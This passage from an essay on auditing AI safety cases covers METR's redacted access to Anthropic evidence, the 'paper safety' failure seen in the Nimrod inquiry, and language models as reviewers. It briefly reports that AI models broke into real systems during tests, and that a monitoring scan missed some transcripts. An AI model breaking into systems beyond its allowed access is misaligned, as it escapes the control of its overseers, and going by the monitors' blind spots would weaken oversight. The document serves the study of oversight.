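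Readers did not get the same access as METR. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk. This is better than disclosing nothing, but readers have to take more on trust when METR relies on evidence they can't see. It would help if a second evaluator with the same access checked some of METR's conclusions.

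Preparing for an audit can expose mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR later noticed a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case.

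### When a safety case becomes paperwork

All this work is wasted if the safety case only confirms what its author already believed. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and see the same worry in Greenblatt's complaint about "epistemic effects". The Nimrod aircraft is the standard example. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years.

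Greenblatt wants developers to collect evidence instead, but Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to do that. The people who write it identify hazards at the start, try to remove each one or make it less likely, and keep a log. Someone with the authority then accepts the remaining risk, and the work continues until the system goes out of use. On this view, Greenblatt's objection applies to the kind of safety case AI developers have proposed, which they would write after finishing the model.

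This is a fair description of good practice, but it only partly answers the objection. The defence industry that produced the Nimrod's safety case had these methods available, and the case still became a paperwork exercise. The assumption behind that case also has a counterpart in AI. Weeks of public use without a major incident are real evidence about a model, as METR says, but they can make a weak argument seem stronger than it is.

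An auditor can look for signs that the safety case changed something, such as a delayed release, an extra test or a weakened claim. Dated versions make this easy to check. She can also ask the author which piece of evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently, because an author who can't name one has probably argued backwards from the conclusion. METR wanted the pilot report to identify such evidence.

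### Language models as reviewers

Thorough audits take skilled people a lot of time, but language models might be able to do some of the work. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using them to find defeaters, and Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August report.

Models are useful for reviewing more material than people can read. After the missed transcripts were discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But the earlier scan had also used an AI agent, so a model can search a large amount of material and still look in the wrong place.

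An auditor also has to connect pieces of evidence and decide which to believe. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) comes closer to this work by having models investigate crimes in a simulated city. The models must find and connect records without a list of suspects, and sometimes check a caller's false story against independent records. Even a model that did this well might miss faults it shares with the model under review. For important checks, METR recommends using several different models and having a human verify their judgements, though leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

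A regulator could test a model reviewer the way the coding assistant's developer tests its graders. She would plant faults in a safety case, such as an unsupported generalisation or two test suites treated as independent, and count how many the model finds. If the model catches a serious fault half the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean review is only twice as likely for a sound safety case as for a faulty one.
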